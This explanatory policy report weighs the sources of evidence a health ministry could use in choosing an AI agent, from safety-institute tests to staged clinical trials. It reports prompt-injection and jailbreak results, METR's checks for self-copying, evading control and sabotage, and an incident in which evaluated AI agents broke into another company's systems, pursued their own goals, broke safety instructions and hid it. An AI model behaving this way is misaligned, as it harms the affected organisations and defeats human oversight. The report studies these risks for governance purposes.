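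The UK AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's staff of about 100 have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They have got models to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons and to plan and carry out cyberattacks.

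In April 2026 the institute examined a preview of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. The institute's blog post called it "a step up over previous frontier models", according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*. In May it also published a trend across frontier models. The length of the cyber tasks they could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and the newest models were well above that trend, the AI minister told Parliament (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). A ministry that runs a power grid could use both results. For the health ministry, they are mainly a reason to limit what the agent can reach on its network.

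The institute does not publish everything. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government knew about the institute's assessment of Grok, a model from the American company xAI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models the institute is testing or has access to, because of commercial and security sensitivities (Parallel Parliament (2026)). If a ministry finds no published British result for a model, the institute may have found nothing alarming, reported its findings only to the developer, or never had access to the model.

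Testing by the institute also doesn't mean that a model passed. In June a member of the House of Lords said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had gone ahead with the release. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic may have repaired some of the faults in the meantime. But if a supplier tells the health ministry only that the British government tested its model, the ministry still doesn't know what the testers found.

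The American counterpart, CAISI, signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that the government did not disclose the terms of the agreements.

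One CAISI evaluation is closer to the health ministry's problem. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) compares three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI's testers downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on their own machines, as a ministry might do to keep patients' data in-house. When the testers planted malicious instructions in material that an agent would read, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on the leading American models. When the testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

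The test specifies the model versions and covers an attack that could expose a patient's record. CAISI is independent of DeepSeek, but it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, whose secretary announced the results as proof that American AI dominates. A third country need not dismiss the figures for that reason, since anyone can download the same models and repeat the test. It should be cautious about concluding that an American agent is safe, because the 8% figure still leaves some risk.

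### Joint tests by the international network

The network of AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has tested models jointly. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, members including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on five subjects, such as privacy and violent crime, and had both people and another language model mark the replies. The network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the strength of the safeguards varied by language and by kind of harm. The automatic marker was also less reliable in some languages than in others.

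That second finding may be more useful to a ministry. If the health ministry's supplier uses a language model to mark the agent's replies in a local language, the ministry should ask for a sample that native speakers have also marked. The exercise does not help the ministry choose a product, because the institutes wanted to improve their methods rather than rank models, and they picked two models that were already public.

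Officials from other countries can also learn directly from the network's members. ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that after the Mythos evaluation, Liz Kendall, then the UK's technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. She also promised that Britain would publish best practice in July on evaluating models. Such guidance helps only countries that have people to apply it.

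### METR

METR sometimes tests models before release. OpenAI gave it access to GPT-5 about four weeks before the launch in August 2025. METR measured the model's time horizon, read samples of its reasoning and asked OpenAI to confirm a list of facts about the model's training. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research, by copying itself and evading control, or by sabotaging its developer's work.

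OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's text before METR could publish it, according to *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025). METR chose the methods and drew the conclusion, but OpenAI had a say in what readers learned. METR publishes its findings free of charge and doesn't need a ministry's permission, so any country can read them on the day they appear. However, the findings concern software work and loss of control, and a long time horizon is weak evidence of whether an agent will recognise a heart attack.

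### System cards

A developer usually publishes a system card with the model, before most outside tests appear. The card may also be the only published source of health results. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reports scores on HealthBench, its set of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Doctors wrote the marking criteria for each conversation, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, and another OpenAI model awards the points. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode scored about 46%, compared with about 32% for its predecessor, o3.

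The ministry can conclude from this that the newer model gave better health answers than the older one. The 46% is the share of available points the model earned on deliberately difficult cases, not the proportion of patients who would get a good answer. OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided to publish the result. The figure is for the model, not for the agent that the supplier has built on it.

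### How the sources compare

The last row of the table is for a trial that the ministry runs in its own clinics.

| Source | Does it name the version? | Is it independent of the developer? | How soon does it appear? | Can a third country obtain it? | Does it test the intended use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, if the institute publishes | Yes, but it needs the developer to share the model | Around release, in the case of the Mythos preview | Only the published part | No, mostly cyberattacks and weapons |
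| CAISI | Yes, for DeepSeek | Yes, but it serves a government with its own AI industry | Weeks to months after release | Only the published part | Partly, for attacks on agents |
| International network | Yes | Yes | Months after release | Yes | Partly, for some local languages |
| METR | Yes | Mostly, though the developer may control access and review the text | From release day to several weeks later | Yes | No, mostly software and research |
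| System card | Yes, but not the supplier's product | No | Usually on release day | Yes | Sometimes, with general health questions |
| The ministry's own trial | Yes, if the contract fixes the version | Yes, if the ministry chooses the messages | Weeks or months after the offer | Yes | Yes |

A government deciding whether to allow a model on its market would weigh the rows differently. It can't run a trial of every use its citizens might find, and it needs to know about dangers such as cyberattacks, which the institutes do test. The health ministry would have to produce its most relevant evidence itself, through a trial in the clinics. The evaluation gap is another reason to run that trial, since it comes closest to real use.

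### How access can fail

The published tests depend on developers sharing their models, and the British institute lost some of that access in September 2026. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on the first of the month for approved partners only. It was the first Anthropic model the institute could not test before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

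On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official told Politico that Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

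That seems slightly inconsistent with the institute's recent work. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before the news about Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The American review of GPT-6 Astra may have already finished, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested.

On 12 October, Reuters relayed a Telegraph report that the US administration had since dropped the request (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). That would let American developers again give the institute early access without falling out with their government. The two companies and President Trump's representatives did not immediately comment, so the public evidence for the reversal is largely one newspaper's account. The reversal also leaves developers free to decide whether to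 share a model.

This dispute could have harmed any third country, though none was a party to it. When the institute cannot test a model, it has no result to publish, and a ministry abroad loses one of the few sources of evidence that does not come from the developer. The US order in June cut off a model, Fable 5, whereas the September request threatened the evidence about models. A loss of evidence is easier to overlook because nobody's service stops working.

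American testing is no easier for outsiders to examine. The administration's order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 3 August the White House said it had finished a voluntary framework for these tests, but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

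Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit organisation, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Keeping individual test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn from them. The list of risks and the standard for passing are less sensitive, and without them the health ministry cannot tell what it means if a supplier says its model has been through the American review.

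#### What the British committee found

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the British Parliament's cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. One is that the government has no statutory powers to obtain access to models. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and works with whatever developers agree to provide. The committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about how safe a model is.

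The other gaps include a lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims and a lack of powers to restrict or halt a deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as open-weight models. It recommends combining several kinds of measures, including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

British powers of access would make the institute's results more reliable, but they might apply to few of the most advanced models. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of these. A foreign developer could respond to a demanding law by launching later in Britain, or not at all. A third country would benefit only if the institute published its findings, and the government now often declines to publish them.

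### Testing capacity in the middle powers

Many governments have started to build their own capacity to test AI models. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others cannot make a developer change its model.

The rules on testing are also weaker than their number suggests. The survey found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, in sixteen of the jurisdictions, but only six are in binding law. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow for an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they offer a choice. Most name a kind of test, such as safety testing, without defining a failing result. Only two call for human uplift testing, which measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do.

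These figures describe rules more than skills, and the survey left out defence and national security, where some governments may do their most serious testing. It also sampled fairly influential economies, and the invented ministry's country may well be worse off than most of them.

Such a ministry can still borrow other countries' methods. Singapore publishes a testing framework, AI Verify, and a 2026 starter kit for testing applications built on language models. Japan requires suppliers to its government to complete check sheets. It also tests their systems before release and verifies them again after a major update to the model. New South Wales, an Australian state, requires its agencies to ask whether a system can be shut down without resisting. None of these methods requires access to an unreleased model or an agreement with its developer. A ministry can copy Japan's approach by writing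 it into a contract.

### A trial in the setting of use

The US state of Utah, though not a national government, is a recent example of a government that collects evidence while it deploys a system. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The AI may choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

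Doctors check the system less as it treats more patients:

| Patients | What the physician does | What happens to a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | The physician can stop it before it reaches the patient |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | The physician can correct it after the patient has the prescription |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | It may go unnoticed, but the sample shows how common such mistakes are |

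The pilot is too recent to provide much evidence about safety, but its design is instructive. Suppose the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in a hundred. The chance that the first 100 patients would include no such mistake is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the first stage alone could easily miss the problem. For the first 500 patients, the chance is only 0.7%. The second stage therefore supplies most of the evidence, but it means finding some mistakes late. That delay seems acceptable for acne creams but would not be for chest pain.

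The health ministry could add an earlier stage, often called shadow mode, in which the agent drafts a reply to each message but nobody sends it, and nurses answer as usual. Officials then compare the agent's replies with the nurses'. Next, nurses could approve the agent's replies before they go out, as Utah's physicians do, and check less as the evidence grows. Real messages are also harder for a model to identify as a test.

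Utah counts patients, but for the clinics the ministry should count urgent messages. Only about one message in a hundred is urgent, so the first 500 would contain about five urgent ones. The agent in the earlier example, which treats one urgent message in 50 as routine, would probably get all five right. The next table compares it with a much better agent, which misses one urgent message in 500.

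| Rule for passing | Chance that the weaker agent passes | Chance that the better agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| No misses in 5 urgent messages | 90% | 99% |
| No misses in 100 | 13% | 82% |
| No misses in 300 | 0.2% | 55% |
| At most one miss in 300 | 1.7% | 88% |

Over 300 messages, allowing one miss is a better rule than allowing none. It still stops nearly all the weaker agents and lets most of the better ones through, whereas allowing none would reject almost half of them.

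The ministry can use the earlier calculation to estimate what this trial is worth. In that calculation, a test that passed 90% of sound models and 20% of unsound ones was worth up to 4.3 million per model. If an unsound agent misses one in 50 urgent messages and a sound one misses one in 500, the trial with 300 messages is worth up to about 7.6 million. It is worth more than the earlier test because far fewer unsound agents would pass.

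The clinics receive about 100 urgent messages a day, so a shadow trial covering all of them would collect 300 in three days. A single small clinic with a fiftieth of the messages would need about five months. Officials could also use old messages, checked against hospital records to find emergencies the nurses missed. A trial that treated the nurses' judgement as always right would count the agent as wrong whenever it noticed one of those emergencies.

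In shadow mode the supplier's system still reads real messages, so before the trial begins the ministry must either settle where the data go or remove the details that identify patients. The ministry also has to wait for the later stages to learn how people respond to the agent's advice, and whether nurses grow careless when they approve hundreds of good replies in a row. Ordinary patients will not send hidden instructions, so a tester, ideally one the supplier did not choose, has to attack the agent deliberately.

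The result applies only to the version the ministry tested. When the supplier changes the model, the ministry can run the same 300 messages again in an afternoon, if the contract requires the supplier to give notice of the change. The ministry should keep those messages out of the supplier's training data.

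## Could the Report be made to serve deployment decisions, and should it?

A ministry that runs its own trial of a model still has to gather the rest of its information about that model from scattered documents. The Report could compile some of it.

Researchers discussed international assessments of AI before the Report existed. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus, modelled on bodies such as the IPCC. *Proposal for an International Panel* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), published later that year, calls for a panel on AI safety. One of its seven co-authors, Dario Amodei, runs Anthropic, whose models any such panel would have to discuss.

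The most detailed plan came from a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School held in July 2024, when only the Report's interim version was out. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) concluded that no single institution could do everything, because including more countries slows the work and requiring peer review excludes the companies' newest data. They recommended a broad UN report, written over several years with help from governments, and a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI, written by independent scientists. The International AI Safety Report is close to the yearly report they proposed.

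These proposals are mainly about helping governments agree on the science. Helping a ministry choose a product would require other changes.

### More frequent updates

If every update came out 2.1 months after its evidence cut-off, as the 2026 edition did, and ministries made their decisions evenly over time, the average age of the newest evidence, in months, would be:

average age = 2.1 + (interval between updates ÷ 2)

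The last column of the table uses METR's finding that time horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Interval between updates | Average age of the evidence | Growth in time horizons over that time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.1 months | 4.8 times |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 2.7 times |
| 3 months | 3.6 months | 2.0 times |
| 1 month | 2.6 months | 1.6 times |

Quarterly updates would remove more than half of the delay. Monthly updates would remove only one more month, because most of the remaining delay comes from writing and review. To go faster, Bengio's team would have to shorten the review, which would somewhat weaken the Report's authority.

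Quarterly updates would also be a lot of work. If the Expert Advisory Panel still met at least twice for each one, it would meet at least eight times a year. The existing Key Updates take less work because they cover only part of the subject. Publishing dated corrections would be easier. When an AI system first does something on the Report's list of things AI cannot do, one sentence on the website would be enough to warn officials.

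The health ministry would gain less from this than a security agency would. The ministry's agent may run on a cheaper or older model, and the ministry would not learn how that model treats patients from recent news about frontier models.

### A fixed scale of likelihood and confidence

If the Report used a likelihood scale like the IPCC's, the ministry's advisers could start from its probability range for "likely" when they estimate the chance of a serious failure, instead of guessing what the word means.

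Publishing probabilities would attract political pressure, in addition to the problems of thin evidence and misread terms. Pouget and colleagues single out the likelihood of future scenarios as a subject on which political interests could dilute an assessment that policymakers help draft. Dozens of governments and companies would have a reason to press for lower probabilities, even though Bengio has the final say over the wording and no nominee could force a change.

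The Report could provide part of the benefit without any numbers by stating whether each hedge is there because nobody has studied the question, the studies conflict, or experts disagree about the future. A ministry would then know when its own trial could settle the question, which is often possible when nobody has studied it but hardly ever when experts disagree about AI systems in 2035.

### An annex of test results by model

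An annex could collect what testers have published about each model. Two entries, filled in from results already described, might look like this:

| | DeepSeek R1-0528 | GPT-5, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce | OpenAI, the developer |
| Access | Testers ran downloaded copies on their own machines | Full |
| Test | Malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads | 1,000 difficult health conversations |
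| Result | 12 times more likely to obey than leading American models | About 46% of the available points |
| Not covered | Messages from real patients | The product a supplier builds on the model |

An official in a small ministry could read this in a minute, whereas finding the originals might take days. There is some demand for it in China as well as in the West. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, recommends that countries coordinate their model evaluations so that others can compare and review the evidence. Its survey of 24 countries found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. Yi Zeng, who co-led the work, was China's nominee when the UK government published the Report's interim version.

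The annex would have problems. The two results above come from different tests and cannot be compared, but a hurried reader might compare them anyway. An untested model would have no bad entries and could look safe. Developers choose much of what they publish, so the annex would reflect their selection. Revising it with every new version would be steady clerical work and a poor use of the 30 or so researchers who write the Report. A university or a standards body could maintain it separately, and the Report could point to it.

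### A link to the institutes that test

Part of the Report's secretariat sits at the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models. But the interim version drew only on published sources, and Pouget and colleagues listed as a limitation that it had no way to use classified or company data. A formal link between the Report and the institutes that test models could bring in their unpublished results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, records a suggestion from Oxford Martin School researchers that the institutes jointly produce a report once or twice a year.

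Pouget and colleagues considered the network of institutes as a possible permanent host for the Report, along with the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations. They rated the network mixed on independence from governments and companies, weak on global inclusiveness, and strong on robustness to political disputes, partly because they thought its small, technical membership made dramatic disagreements unlikely. The rating for robustness now looks too high, given the dispute between Washington and London over early access in September 2026.

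Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle for a ministry. Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could filter, combine and anonymise company data before publication. That would improve the Report's general findings, but learning that two of five unnamed models had failed a test would not help anyone choose between suppliers. If the writers named the models but kept the evidence secret, readers would have to take the result on trust.

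### Guidance by type of use

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) holds that evaluators must assess the whole deployed system, including its tools, setting and users, as well as the model. It gives an example from India, where AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight partly because a care network already existed to treat those it identified, which a buyer would have missed by looking only at the software's accuracy.

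Guidance organised by use could include that kind of lesson. For an agent that answers patients' questions, it might advise a ministry to measure missed emergencies instead of average accuracy, and to have native speakers grade the replies. Such advice would go out of date slowly, because it depends more on the task than on the model.

Advice on what to test would, however, strain the Report's neutrality, because it is close to a recommendation. The Report's writers are also mostly AI researchers, and nurses would need to help write a page on triage. A companion document written by other people would avoid both problems. Singapore did something similar when it published its principles for managing agents alongside a consensus on research.

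Countries could also pool what they learn. In *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (The Global Observatory, 2025), Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University describes how governments assess their own epidemic risks and report them to the World Health Organization, which compiles the results. She also describes shared data hubs from which each country makes its own assessment. If ten health ministries reported how often their agents missed emergencies, an eleventh would have a better starting estimate than any in the Report. Fournier-Tombs warns that national reports vary in quality and that some arrive late or incomplete, so the eleventh ministry would need to know how each of the others had counted missed emergencies.

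### The case against verdicts

None of these changes would require the Report to declare a model fit or unfit for use, and there are good reasons for it not to start doing so.

Judging particular models could weaken the Report's authority. Nominees from rival countries can comment on the same text partly because it does not condemn any company's product. Pouget and colleagues recount that the Irish member of the panel still dissented from the interim version because its general tone was "excessively negative". A text that failed a particular company's model would draw far more serious objections. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the balance between science and politics as fragile and warns that institutions that lose it also lose their authority.

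The governments that nominate reviewers have interests in the result, much as the US commerce secretary had in CAISI's results for DeepSeek. Neither China nor the United States would be likely to accept a verdict that the other's officials had reviewed. The companies that comment on drafts would be reviewing judgements on their competitors.

Verdicts would also go out of date faster than the rest of the Report. A verdict on Fable 5 as Anthropic first released it would have been wrong about its safeguards within about three weeks, long before any review of the draft could finish.

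But a government that cannot test models must rely on the developer's assurances. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It compares AI with medicines and aircraft, which independent assessors must examine, and concludes that without such scrutiny, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". A neutral stance can also favour one party. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) argues that the UN panel's apparent attempt at neutrality is itself political, because its definition of AI leaves out the people who build the systems. A similar criticism would apply to a review that described failures in general and never named the companies responsible.

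This reply shows that poorer states need help, but named test results and methods they can repeat would help them more than a verdict. The same agent might be good enough to book appointments but too dangerous to judge chest pain, so any verdict would have to specify a use, a language and a level of supervision. An international team could not know these for every clinic. A government that accepted its verdict would be trusting another outsider instead of the developer, whereas it could check the test results and methods itself.

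### What climate science and medicine suggest

The IPCC assesses climate science but does not approve power stations. An authority deciding on a coal plant combines the IPCC's findings with facts about the plant, and an engineer can calculate the emissions from the coal it will burn. The failure rate of a particular AI agent cannot be calculated from the Report's findings in this way, so the lack of product assessments in the Report is a bigger problem for governments than the lack of project assessments from the IPCC.

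Climate science also moves more slowly. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a proposal that a leading machine-learning conference organise similar work on AI. Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line.

That process suggests that verdicts would be vulnerable to pressure. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) noted that the IPCC's need for consensus exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred conservative estimates. They expected a similar body for AI to face such pressure, given developers' commercial incentives to play down the risks. Governments would presumably bargain harder over a sentence about their own country's leading company than over one about the world's climate.

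Medicine separates the tasks differently. Researchers who write systematic reviews collect the trials of a treatment and estimate how well it works, but they do not license it. A regulator licenses a company's product for a stated use after examining data that the company must submit. Smaller regulators do not have to repeat all of this work. Under WHO guidance, a regulator may give weight to another's assessment if the product is the same and the regulator relying on the assessment remains responsible for its own decision.

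This separation supports keeping verdicts out of the Report. But systematic reviews give results for named drugs, so the comparison also supports adding an annex that names models.

The health ministry cannot copy the smaller regulators, because there is no established licensing system for frontier models to rely on. The British and American institutes test models without approving them. A drug also has the same contents in every country, whereas an AI agent may work well in English and badly in Tigrinya, and its developer can change it overnight. The ministry could still rely on foreign tests for properties that vary little between countries, such as whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a document, and test language and triage itself. Even the foreign results need some caution, since safeguards are often weaker in less common languages.

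### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Pouget and colleagues had wanted governments to help write the UN's assessment to win their support, but the UN chose independent scientists.

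The preliminary report of July 2026 has a broader scope than the 2026 Report. It covers benefits as well as risks, and its seven areas include the economy, the environment, human rights and child safety. It also covers privacy and bias, which Bengio and colleagues dropped from the 2026 Report, but leaves out military uses, as the panel's mandate requires. The preliminary report relies on the 2026 Report for several points, including the evidence dilemma, so a ministry that finds the same statement in both should not count it twice.

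The most useful passage for the health ministry is about translation. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has rendered "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" as "diabetes". The panel concludes that AI systems are not ready for high-stakes settings unless somebody has adapted, constrained and tested them for the local language and culture. This conclusion is closer to a standard for the clinics' agent than anything in the 2026 Report, but it doesn't define how good a test result has to be.

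The panel will not judge products. It aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and under its disclaimer, mentioning a company's product does not imply UN endorsement. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

Between annual reports the panel publishes thematic briefs. It has planned briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance measures work, and may add others on particular sectors. The first, published on 21 September, was about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises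 the findings. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring either.

Experts at a Brookings dialogue were discussing the breach on 23 July, so the brief took at least two months. It shows that an international scientific body can examine a named company's failure without waiting for its next annual report. A ministry considering an agent from OpenAI, or from any developer that trains its agents in similar ways, could ask what has changed since. It would not learn from the brief whether the agent is safe in a clinic.

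The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a later summary from the UN's innovation network (UNIN) dated 20 November, is closer to the ministry's problem. It notes that countries can use test sets developed with native speakers to check how systems perform in their own languages, and it mentions documented benefits from health applications designed for one specific task. The ministry could take those benefits as a reason to compare the general-purpose agent with a simpler tool that only sorts messages by urgency.

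The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, about a month before the Geneva summit, according to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. If a third edition of the International AI Safety Report appears for that summit, governments will receive two reviews within weeks of each other, both led at least partly by Bengio. Publishing them six months apart would serve governments better, because a ministry would never have to wait long for a recent review and neither team would have to work faster.
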